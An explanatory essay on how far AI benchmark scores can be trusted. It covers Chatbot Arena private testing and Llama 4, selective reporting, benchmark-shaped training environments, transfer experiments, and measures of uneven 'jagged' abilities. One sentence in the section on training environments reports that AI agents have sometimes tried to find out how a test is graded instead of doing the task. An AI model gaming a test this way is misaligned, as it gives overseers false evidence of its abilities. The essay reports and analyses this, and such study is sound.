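A model that was 10 points better than another on the old ImageNet pictures was therefore about 11 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a 10-point lead grew to about 17 points. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models got almost exactly their original ImageNet scores.

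The size of the test helps explain why so much tuning did so little harm. The original ImageNet test has 50,000 pictures, so the score of a model with 80 percent accuracy has a standard error of about 0.18 points. If researchers picked the best of 1,000 equally good models, its score would be only about 0.6 points too high. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the same choice would add about 9 points. The comparison is rough because real models' errors are not independent and hill-climbing builds each version on the last, but it suggests this kind of selection inflates scores much more on small tests.

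The ImageNet result is reassuring about choosing among methods but less so about preparing for the test, because most researchers in that period trained on the same fixed collection of labelled pictures. They couldn't easily collect a million more that resembled the test. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so they can add material that resembles a benchmark.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

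Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the organisation that runs it, turns the votes into ratings with a method like the one for ranking chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a model rated $d$ points above another should win a share of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of their contests. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51 percent.

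When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. LMArena said soon afterwards that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of its contests, which showed that the customized model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

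The arena mostly measures which answers people like, so the lower rank doesn't prove that Maverick was a bad model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines many benchmarks, ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release. But anyone who took 1417 to be the product's rating was misled.

Singh and colleagues found that the entry was one of many. In contests they collected from January to March 2025, they counted 27 unnamed Meta models in the main arena and 10 from Google. A developer could test versions privately and then decide which to release. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few contests.

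To see what developers could gain from private testing, researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The first gap is well within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each copy, so a developer who picks the higher-rated copy can gain rank from random error alone. The second gap is about as large as chance would easily produce, so it probably includes a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

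The gain for a company with dozens of versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. LMArena's own analysis puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and finds that it disappears as new votes come in. That estimate seems plausible if the versions differ only by luck. An 11-point lead is small, since it means winning 51.6 percent of contests instead of half, but it can be worth several places where ratings are close together.

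LMArena's first defence was that it publishes a rating only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing, because a developer that has seen all the ratings can release the version with the highest one. LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for, and that Cohere had itself tested nine.

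To address part of the problem, LMArena planned to mark a released model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if its developer tested more than 10 versions at once. New votes remove the part of the winner's lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from tailoring the model to voters' tastes. The Decoder reported that LMArena considers it "a positive thing" if private testing helps developers fit their models to what millions of people prefer. Such tailoring would help everyone if voters reward more accurate answers, but if they reward extra emoticons, it would only improve the model's place on the leaderboard.

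Singh and colleagues tested what models learn from such data by training a model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 percent arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests like those in the arena, rose from 23.5 percent with no arena data to 49.9 percent with the most, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human voters. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings and the arena's have a correlation of 98.6 percent. But that correlation comes from models in general, and might be weaker for models trained to do well on one of the two.

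### Choosing which results to publish

Developers usually announce a model with a table of scores they have chosen. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that they can therefore report only the scores on benchmarks where the model does well and leave out the rest.

Publishing only favorable results can make a model look much better than its rival, even if every published number is correct. Suppose a new model matches its rival on average over 20 benchmarks, but the difference on each one varies by about 3 points in either direction. If the developer publishes only the five results that most favor the new model, it will appear to be about 3.6 points ahead.

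Meta seems to have gone further with Llama 4. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported in January 2026. A table made that way doesn't show how any single model performs across all the benchmarks. LeCun was on bad terms with the company by then, but LMArena's statement confirms the substance of his claim for one of the scores.

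A developer can also be involved in creating a benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, that this was kept secret until the company announced its o3 model, and that only a verbal agreement barred it from training on the problems. This is a good reason to want independent tests, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

If selective reporting were common and effective, models should look better on benchmarks for which developers publish scores than on those for which they don't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked for this by estimating models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published a score and from ten for which none had. The difference was not statistically significant.

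This is some of the better evidence against the cynical view, because it covers the industry and not just the worst cases. But it rests on only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily miss a modest effect. It would also miss any preparation that raises scores on both groups, and an average over many developers is weak evidence about one that behaves as Meta did in 2025.

### Training environments modelled on benchmarks

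In the last stages of training, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Each task needs an environment, such as a software project or an imitation website, and a program that grades the result, so someone has to decide which tasks to build.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, observed in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models did very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and, when told about it, bring back the first. He thinks the choice of training tasks could explain much of this gap. He suggested that developers want good scores on release day and so, perhaps without meaning to, take inspiration from the tests when they design training tasks. If models also generalize poorly from what they practise, they will be less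 useful than their scores suggest.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorising every technique, and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first.

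Practice has made the first student's contest result less informative about anything else, though it hasn't made the student a worse programmer. Many people would do well after 10,000 hours of practice, so we learn little about this student's general ability, whereas a good result after 100 hours is hard to explain without talent. A benchmark score is likewise hard to interpret without knowing how much practice went into it, and developers rarely disclose that.

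Sutskever was partly repeating what he had heard, but interviews from early 2026 give a fuller picture of the market for training environments. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter, drawn from leading developers, smaller AI companies and firms that build these environments. Some of the environments they describe are similar to benchmarks. A typical coding task asks the model to repair a project until its tests pass, as in SWE-bench Verified, and one company, Prime Intellect, offers to pay for environments based on prominent benchmarks. One researcher said the best people to build training tasks are probably those who create benchmarks that people actually use.

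The same interviews suggest that developers have targets besides benchmarks. Office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets, was a major area of growth. Coding tasks were becoming more like an engineer's actual job. One founder said developers look for tasks that are both valuable and measurable. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, so a developer that aimed only at benchmarks would be paying a lot for practice that customers never notice. However, most interviewees were anonymous, and many had environments to sell.

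Developers' choices can favour a benchmark even when they don't train the model on its tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) discloses that the researchers considered results on the Toolathlon leaderboard when they chose which model to start from and which to learn from. They later used Toolathlon as one of their tests. AI agents have also sometimes pursued a score themselves by trying to find out how a test is graded instead of just doing the task.

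### Does the practice carry over?

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) provides evidence that preparing a model for one coding benchmark can fail to help with other coding. It compared seven models that had extra training for SWE-bench with their original versions on three other coding benchmarks. The share of correct answers fell from 52.4 to 43.1 percent after the extra training.

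Almost half of the new failures were formatting errors. The trained models wrapped their answers in the tags and explanations of a coding agent, and the test program couldn't read them. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 52.9 percent to 5.8 percent on a test of writing single functions, while a 32-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training rose from 64.1 to 66.6 percent. Both had gained more than 13 points on SWE-bench. The smaller model had learned the agent's format along with the skill, but the larger one appeared to drop the format when it wasn't needed.

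*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has results for much newer models. It uses the slang word "benchmaxxing" for optimizing towards a benchmark without using its test items. It also repeats an experiment called MaxxBench, which makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. With these changes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0 percent.

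Those drops are substantial, but as usual, the altered tasks may be harder. The drops may also not all be due to developers aiming at the benchmark. On 9 of 63 tasks in a different benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, which suggests that test material may have leaked into its training. A model that still completes about two thirds of the altered tasks has plainly learned more than how to do the originals.

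The best evidence on the other side is an experiment by the company Surge AI, reported in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks that experts had written in the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line. They checked that none of the tasks overlapped with the six benchmarks they tested the model on, four of which came out after they had collected the tasks.

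| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The model improved on all six benchmarks. In SWE-Marathon, an agent must build complete systems, which can take hours. This was unlike anything in the training, and the benchmark used a harness the model had not trained with. A rise from one task to five could be luck by itself, but the combined improvement on the benchmarks released later was statistically significant.

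Mehta and colleagues also read the model's work before and after training. Before training, a typical failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature. In the cases they read, the original model had dropped a requirement, tested too narrowly, broken something that used to work or relied on an assumption it never checked. After training, it avoided these mistakes on the same tasks. The reward had encouraged this by giving partial credit for each requirement but no credit if the model broke an existing feature. Programmers need to avoid these mistakes on any project, so in this case practice in a benchmark's format did teach the model some programming.

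Surge AI sells training tasks, so it has an interest in this result. The study reports a single training run, and two of the "before" scores came from public leaderboards. When the team ran the original model on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5 percent instead of the leaderboard's 31.0, so differences in set-up can change a score by several points. Using the higher leaderboard score makes the reported gain on DeepSWE smaller, but the team did no such check for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

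Even so, tricks that suit one test can't easily explain gains on six benchmarks, two of them in unfamiliar harnesses. The improvement is broader than the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues described, in which gains don't extend beyond a single benchmark. But all six benchmarks test agents on computer tasks, mostly programming, with results that a program can check. A model could improve on all six without getting better at other kinds of tasks.

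## How uneven are language models' abilities, and can the unevenness be measured?

Training that makes a model better at programming and little else makes its abilities more uneven. Researchers call this jaggedness, or spikiness, when they compare it with the human pattern. A jagged model does very well on some tasks that people find hard and fails others that people find easy. The more jagged a model is, the less we can infer about its general reasoning from a high mathematics score.

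### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He reasoned that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning only recently, so the skills that feel effortless to people may need the most computation. People now call this observation Moravec's paradox, and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of the subject with it.

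The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They assigned the consultants at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some did 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe. Among them, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work that graders rated over 40 percent higher.

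The other group got a business case that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the right answer. On this case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. This result comes from a single task and a model that is now several generations old. The study's lasting contribution is the idea of a jagged frontier between tasks the model can and can't do. According to Morris and colleagues' summary, this frontier didn't follow how difficult the tasks seemed to people.

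In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities mostly grow together from birth to adulthood. By November 2025 AI developers were using similar language, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called AI systems "still spikey".

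### The jaggedness index

All of this was description by example. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to put a number on it. Scores on different tests have different units, so they first convert each one to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. For task $i$, with model score $x_i$, human average $\mu_i$ and human standard deviation $\sigma_i$,

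$$z'_i = \max\left(-C, \min\left(C, \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right).$$

The outer part of the formula clips the result at a limit $C$, for example 3. Without a limit, one task at which a computer is absurdly better than people, such as multiplying long numbers, would swamp everything else. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i - \bar{z}')^2}$$

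The index measures only how much a model's lead or deficit relative to people varies from task to task. A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse at everything.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two Google models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids.

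| | AIME 2025 | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | Average z | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average ± standard deviation) | 6.24 ± 3.5 | | 64.2% ± 22.8 | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

In this example, the newer Gemini model does better on both tests. It improved more on the one where Gemini had been weak, so its abilities became more even and the index fell by 0.60.

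### What two tasks can't establish

Morris and colleagues give these numbers only to illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two z-scores, so it doesn't measure the model's other abilities.

Part of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 also comes from scores nearing the maximum the tests allow. The maximum AIME score is 15, which gives a z-score of 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro was already close to that. On ARC-AGI-1 the highest possible z-score is 1.57. A model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47, whatever its real strengths. So as scores approach the maximum, the index moves towards a value that depends on the tests instead of the model.

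Adding a single task can reverse the trend. On an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a test of reading analogue clocks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 18.9 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 28.9 percent and people 90.7 percent. If the standard deviation among people is below about 20 points, which seems likely when the average is that high, both models are more than three standard deviations below the human average and the formula clips both to −3. With clocks as the third task, the index is then 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, which makes the newer model more jagged even though it is better at reading clocks.

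There is no neutral list of tasks for measuring how uneven a model's abilities are. Morris and colleagues discuss basing such a list on psychologists' categories of mental ability, on practical skills, or on what people use AI for. The psychological lists have a manageable ten to twenty categories, but a model might have abilities that no human category covers. Lists of work skills are closer to what users care about, but they range from 232 activities in one American database to about 14,000 skills in a European one.

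The choice of human baseline matters just as much. The example compares Gemini with talented students on the AIME, who qualified by doing well in an earlier contest, but with ordinary adults whom researchers recruited online on ARC-AGI-1. If ordinary adults averaged 1 correct answer on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 1, both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would rise to 2.01 and 1.26. Their order would stay the same, but both models would look considerably more jagged.

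### People are uneven too

Morris and colleagues accept that nobody is equally good at everything, so they compare models with groups of people. They count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human average.

An individual person wouldn't score 0 either, so we need to know how large an index has to be before it is strange. If people's results on two tests are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly typical for mental tests, the gap between one person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of 1. About 7 percent of people would then have an index as high as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, but only about 0.3 percent would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. Across many tests, a typical person would have an index of about 0.7.

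These figures are rough, particularly because the two baselines in the example come from different groups of people. But they suggest that a model's jaggedness index has to be well above 0 before its profile is outside the human range, and that the earlier Gemini's profile was probably outside it. A developer who publishes a jaggedness index should also publish the same index for individual people.

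### Is the human pattern the right standard?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept", because a model seems jagged to us to the extent that its profile of abilities differs from ours. If a model's profile were the standard, people would seem unusually bad at long division and unusually good at recognising faces.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a related mistake that Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias. Evaluators can dismiss an ability because a model doesn't exercise it in a recognisably human way, or hold models to standards that people wouldn't meet. Human participants also often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the model gets only the question, so an apparent weakness in the model may come from the test conditions.

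The human standard is the relevant one for interpreting benchmark scores, though, because readers approach them with expectations formed from human exam results. The index measures how wrong those expectations can be. It would be a poor guide to how a model works internally or to whether its abilities are uneven in some absolute sense.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues on economic grounds that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its reliability varies between similar-looking tasks and users can't tell which ones it handles reliably. A weak spot that users know about does less damage because they can avoid it.

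### Olympiad medals and clock faces

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, contains the best-known recent contrast. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people.

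These two results come from different models. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the model with the clock score as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High. The contrast therefore fairly describes what the field as a whole could and couldn't do, but not the abilities of any one model.

Alek Safar built ClockBench from scratch so that its pictures wouldn't already be in the training data. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, the benchmark has 180 clocks with 36 different faces and 720 questions. At its launch in September 2025, Safar tested 11 models and five people. The people read 89.1 percent of the clocks correctly and the best model 13.3 percent. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports a median error of three minutes for the people and one hour for the best model.

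The top score has risen quickly since then. By mid-September 2026, Illingworth found GPT-5.6 Sol Max in first place with 66.7 percent, against 90.7 percent for people. With 180 clocks, the model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the 24-point gap. The model still misreads one clock in three, but it is no longer accurate to say that AI can't tell the time.

### Unevenness within one job

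Clock reading and olympiad mathematics have little in common, so perhaps it isn't surprising that progress in one doesn't bring progress in the other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers much more similar tasks. It estimates how often coding agents finished, without human help, the tasks that the company's own researchers gave them.

Coding agents' success rates can differ widely between tasks that one research engineer might do in the same week. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, the agents had an estimated success rate of 79 percent on tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent on tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users).

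The agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had at least doubled since March, when they were 23 and 13 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents.

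This is better evidence than the clock contrast in one way, since the tasks are real work that nobody chose to make a model fail. But it doesn't establish jaggedness in the strict sense, because serving code may also be harder than monitoring for people, and the published rates include no human baseline to check this. If engineers would also fail far more often at serving code, the agents are uneven in the same way people are.

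### Two proposed causes

In *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on a competition based on the ARC-AGI puzzles, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models can reliably automate a field if the training data cover the knowledge it needs and its tasks give feedback that a program can verify. Fields differ enormously on both conditions, which suggests two reasons why models' abilities are uneven.

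Uneven training data is the simpler of the two explanations. The web is full of worked mathematics problems, but few people write down what time a clock in a photograph shows. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* mentions this as one hypothesis for the clock failures, along with the difficulty of describing a clock face in words.

The related task of drawing clocks shows how skewed data can shape a model. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators for pictures of three clocks. When the request didn't mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 percent of the pictures. When Cazzaniga specified three other times in digits, the 20 most current models got all three clocks right in 34 percent of pictures. Adding a drawn dial to copy from raised that to 75 percent.

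The models could often draw the hands in other positions when they had a drawing to copy, but without one they tended to draw the most common position. This is persuasive evidence about drawing clocks but only suggestive about reading them. Cazzaniga infers the role of the photographs from the pattern of mistakes, and a direct test would train two models on different mixtures of clock pictures.

The second proposed cause is that some tasks can be checked automatically and others can't. In reinforcement learning, a program can easily grade a numerical answer or a piece of software, but not whether advice was wise. Chollet and colleagues note that reasoning models made striking progress in 2025 in olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles, all of which have answers that a program can check.

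That pattern fits the theory, but these fields satisfy both conditions, so we can't use them to separate the effect of checking from the effect of data. The Surge AI experiment, in which training on 1,700 graded coding tasks raised scores on six coding benchmarks, is more direct evidence that such training works. It is less informative about unevenness, because the researchers didn't measure whether abilities outside computer work stayed the same.

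Some of the evidence fits the second cause badly. Clock reading is very easy to check, since a program can draw a clock showing any chosen time and record the answer, yet models were terrible at it. At OpenAI, the agents did far better at monitoring training runs, which seems to require judgement, than at writing serving code, which engineers can run and test. A realistic test of serving code may need a lot of expensive hardware, though, so the feedback might be slower than it looks. Evidently it isn't enough for a task to be checkable, and a developer also has to decide that it is worth training on.

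Illingworth suggests that the gap on clocks narrowed once somebody had made it into a benchmark. Developers may well have added clock pictures to their training data, which would make the rise from 13.3 to 66.7 percent another case of aiming at a test. But a general improvement in the models' vision would also have raised the score, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart without knowing what the developers trained on.

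In the older ClockBench table, two reasoning models surprisingly scored lower than their plain counterparts. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B scored 39.4 percent in its plain version and 14.4 percent in its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8 percent and GPT-5 High 11.1 percent. The extra training on checkable problems may have damaged a skill it didn't reward. The gap could also come from other differences between the versions, or from long reasoning that led the models to abandon a correct first impression.

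*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats both causes as one. It describes training as a limited budget of changes to the language model, which the data and rewards spread unequally over its abilities. Under its assumptions, the paper proves that gains must differ between abilities by at least a certain amount if the same abilities keep getting most of the budget. It also predicts that early concentration of the budget will signal later unevenness, and that training aimed at a neglected ability will revive it. Developers could test both predictions. The second fits what happened with clocks, but so do the other explanations.

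### Are the weak spots filling in?

The strongest reason to doubt that jaggedness will last is that its standard examples quickly become outdated. Leading models no longer make the mistake of saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Drawing a floor plan from photographs takes the kind of spatial understanding that models used to lack. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests agents on this task with 50 apartments and about 20 photographs of each, and Gemini 4 Carbon has tied the human score of 0.586, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

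*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for models' remaining weak spots with 544 items that should be easy for anyone, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The items come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept an item only if at least one model from a panel of strong and cheaper models had failed it, and they dropped a family if fewer than three of four people could solve its original item.

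Even on this selection of easy tasks that recent models had failed, the top five of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, while people got 90.8 percent of the original items right. The best models of late 2026 are therefore more accurate on such tasks than a person working with pen and paper.

The models do less well when they have to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models averaged 85.8 percent. This doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody gave people the same test, and a person who made random slips on 9 percent of answers would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

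If a model with 97 percent accuracy made errors at random, it would get all 16 right about 61 percent of the time. The real figure is much higher, which means that the errors are concentrated in a few families that the model fails repeatedly. Across all the models, 73 percent of wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Part of that concentration reflects the test's design, since 58 percent of the items include a picture, but the pattern also seems to fit Moravec's observation that perception is harder for computers than abstract reasoning.

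Because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the items, their results can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. Some improvement was also to be expected, because later models nearly always do better on tasks that researchers collected because earlier models failed them. Meanwhile, weaknesses that nobody has thought to test remain undetected. Physical work is one area where performance is still poor. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, although a robot's failures have causes besides the model that controls it.

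Improving a model's weakest skills doesn't necessarily make its abilities more even, because its strongest skills are improving too. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The jaggedness index wouldn't capture much of this progress, since it clips scores so that everything more than three standard deviations above people counts the same. A model could go from winning olympiad medals to producing new mathematics while learning to read clocks, and its index would fall. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be temporary, ending when a sufficiently advanced system learns whatever it lacks.

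### What an average leaves out

Suppose one model is one standard deviation better than people on each of four tasks, and another is three standard deviations better on two of them and one worse on the other two. Both average 1, but the first has a jaggedness index of 0 and the second an index of 2. The first model would be much safer for someone who needs all four tasks done, but a poor choice for someone who needs only the two tasks the second does best.

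An overall score can also hide unevenness when models are compared with people. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from 2025 and earlier on skills such as understanding other people's beliefs and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. The best model scored 66.8 overall, almost the same as the average of 66.7 for a group of engineers. But most of the models were much weaker than people at judging their own thinking and knowledge, and good results in social understanding can offset that weakness in the overall score.

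An average also depends on the mix of tasks. Using OpenAI's figures for monitoring and for serving code, an equal mix of the two would give a success rate of 52 percent. The rate would be 74 percent if nine tasks in ten were monitoring, and 30 percent if nine in ten were serving code. The agents are equally capable in all three cases. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and delegate more of it, the average will rise even if the agents don't improve.

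## If abilities are uneven, why do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

A new model usually improves on many benchmarks at once, even though its abilities are uneven. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* begins with Google's release table for Gemini 3, in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks that test quite different skills. When researchers combine many models' scores on many benchmarks, a single statistical dimension, called the general capability factor, accounts for much of the variation.

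The tendency of scores on different benchmarks to rise together is the best statistical argument for reading them as signs of general ability. Psychologists inferred general intelligence in people from the same kind of pattern. But models' scores could rise together even if the benchmarks don't test any ability in common.

### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works somewhat like chess ratings. A chess rating predicts how a player will do against opponents the player has never met, and chess sites rate puzzles on the same scale. Epoch AI likewise gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, predicts a model's score with the formula

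$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. If the two are equal, the predicted score is 50 percent. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the score rises with capability. It is steep if a benchmark's items are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can solve most of the others.

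The scale has no natural zero or unit, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The table shows the scores the formula predicts for both models on WinoGrande and on an invented, harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Claude 2.0 | GPT-5 (high) |
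|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 80% | 93% |
| Invented benchmark | 2.65 | 2 | 8% | 50% |

The same difference in capability is worth 13 points on the easy benchmark and 42 on the hard one.

A program estimates these capabilities and difficulties, which nobody can observe directly, by adjusting them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models took none of the same tests, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

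A single number for capability predicts benchmark scores surprisingly well, although the researchers call it over-simplified. On average, the predictions account for 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71 percent on those with more than 25. The program had about 250 numbers to adjust, so some of this fit probably comes from its flexibility.

### The leading scores

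For the published index, Epoch AI scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The index has no maximum score. In theory, a 10-point gain means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which isn't true of a gain of 10 percentage points on a benchmark.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined it at the top. The previous best was 169, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 23 October for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the same two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also rank first and second on a separate index.

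Small gaps on the index don't mean much. In its data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Scores also move when Epoch AI adds data, because it fits all the models and benchmarks together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but by 23 October they had 169 and 166. The long-run trend is much clearer, with the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

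### What else is in the scores

The ECI formula assumes each model has a single ability, so it can't show how many abilities there are. Principal component analysis, which doesn't make this assumption, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

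When Epoch AI did this with the data behind the ECI, the first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. So models that did well on science questions also tended to do well on coding, mathematics and games. The weights must all be positive if every benchmark correlates positively with every other, so their signs aren't extra evidence.

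The first component can also capture half the variance when benchmarks are only moderately correlated. If 20 benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.5, the first component would capture just over half the variance.

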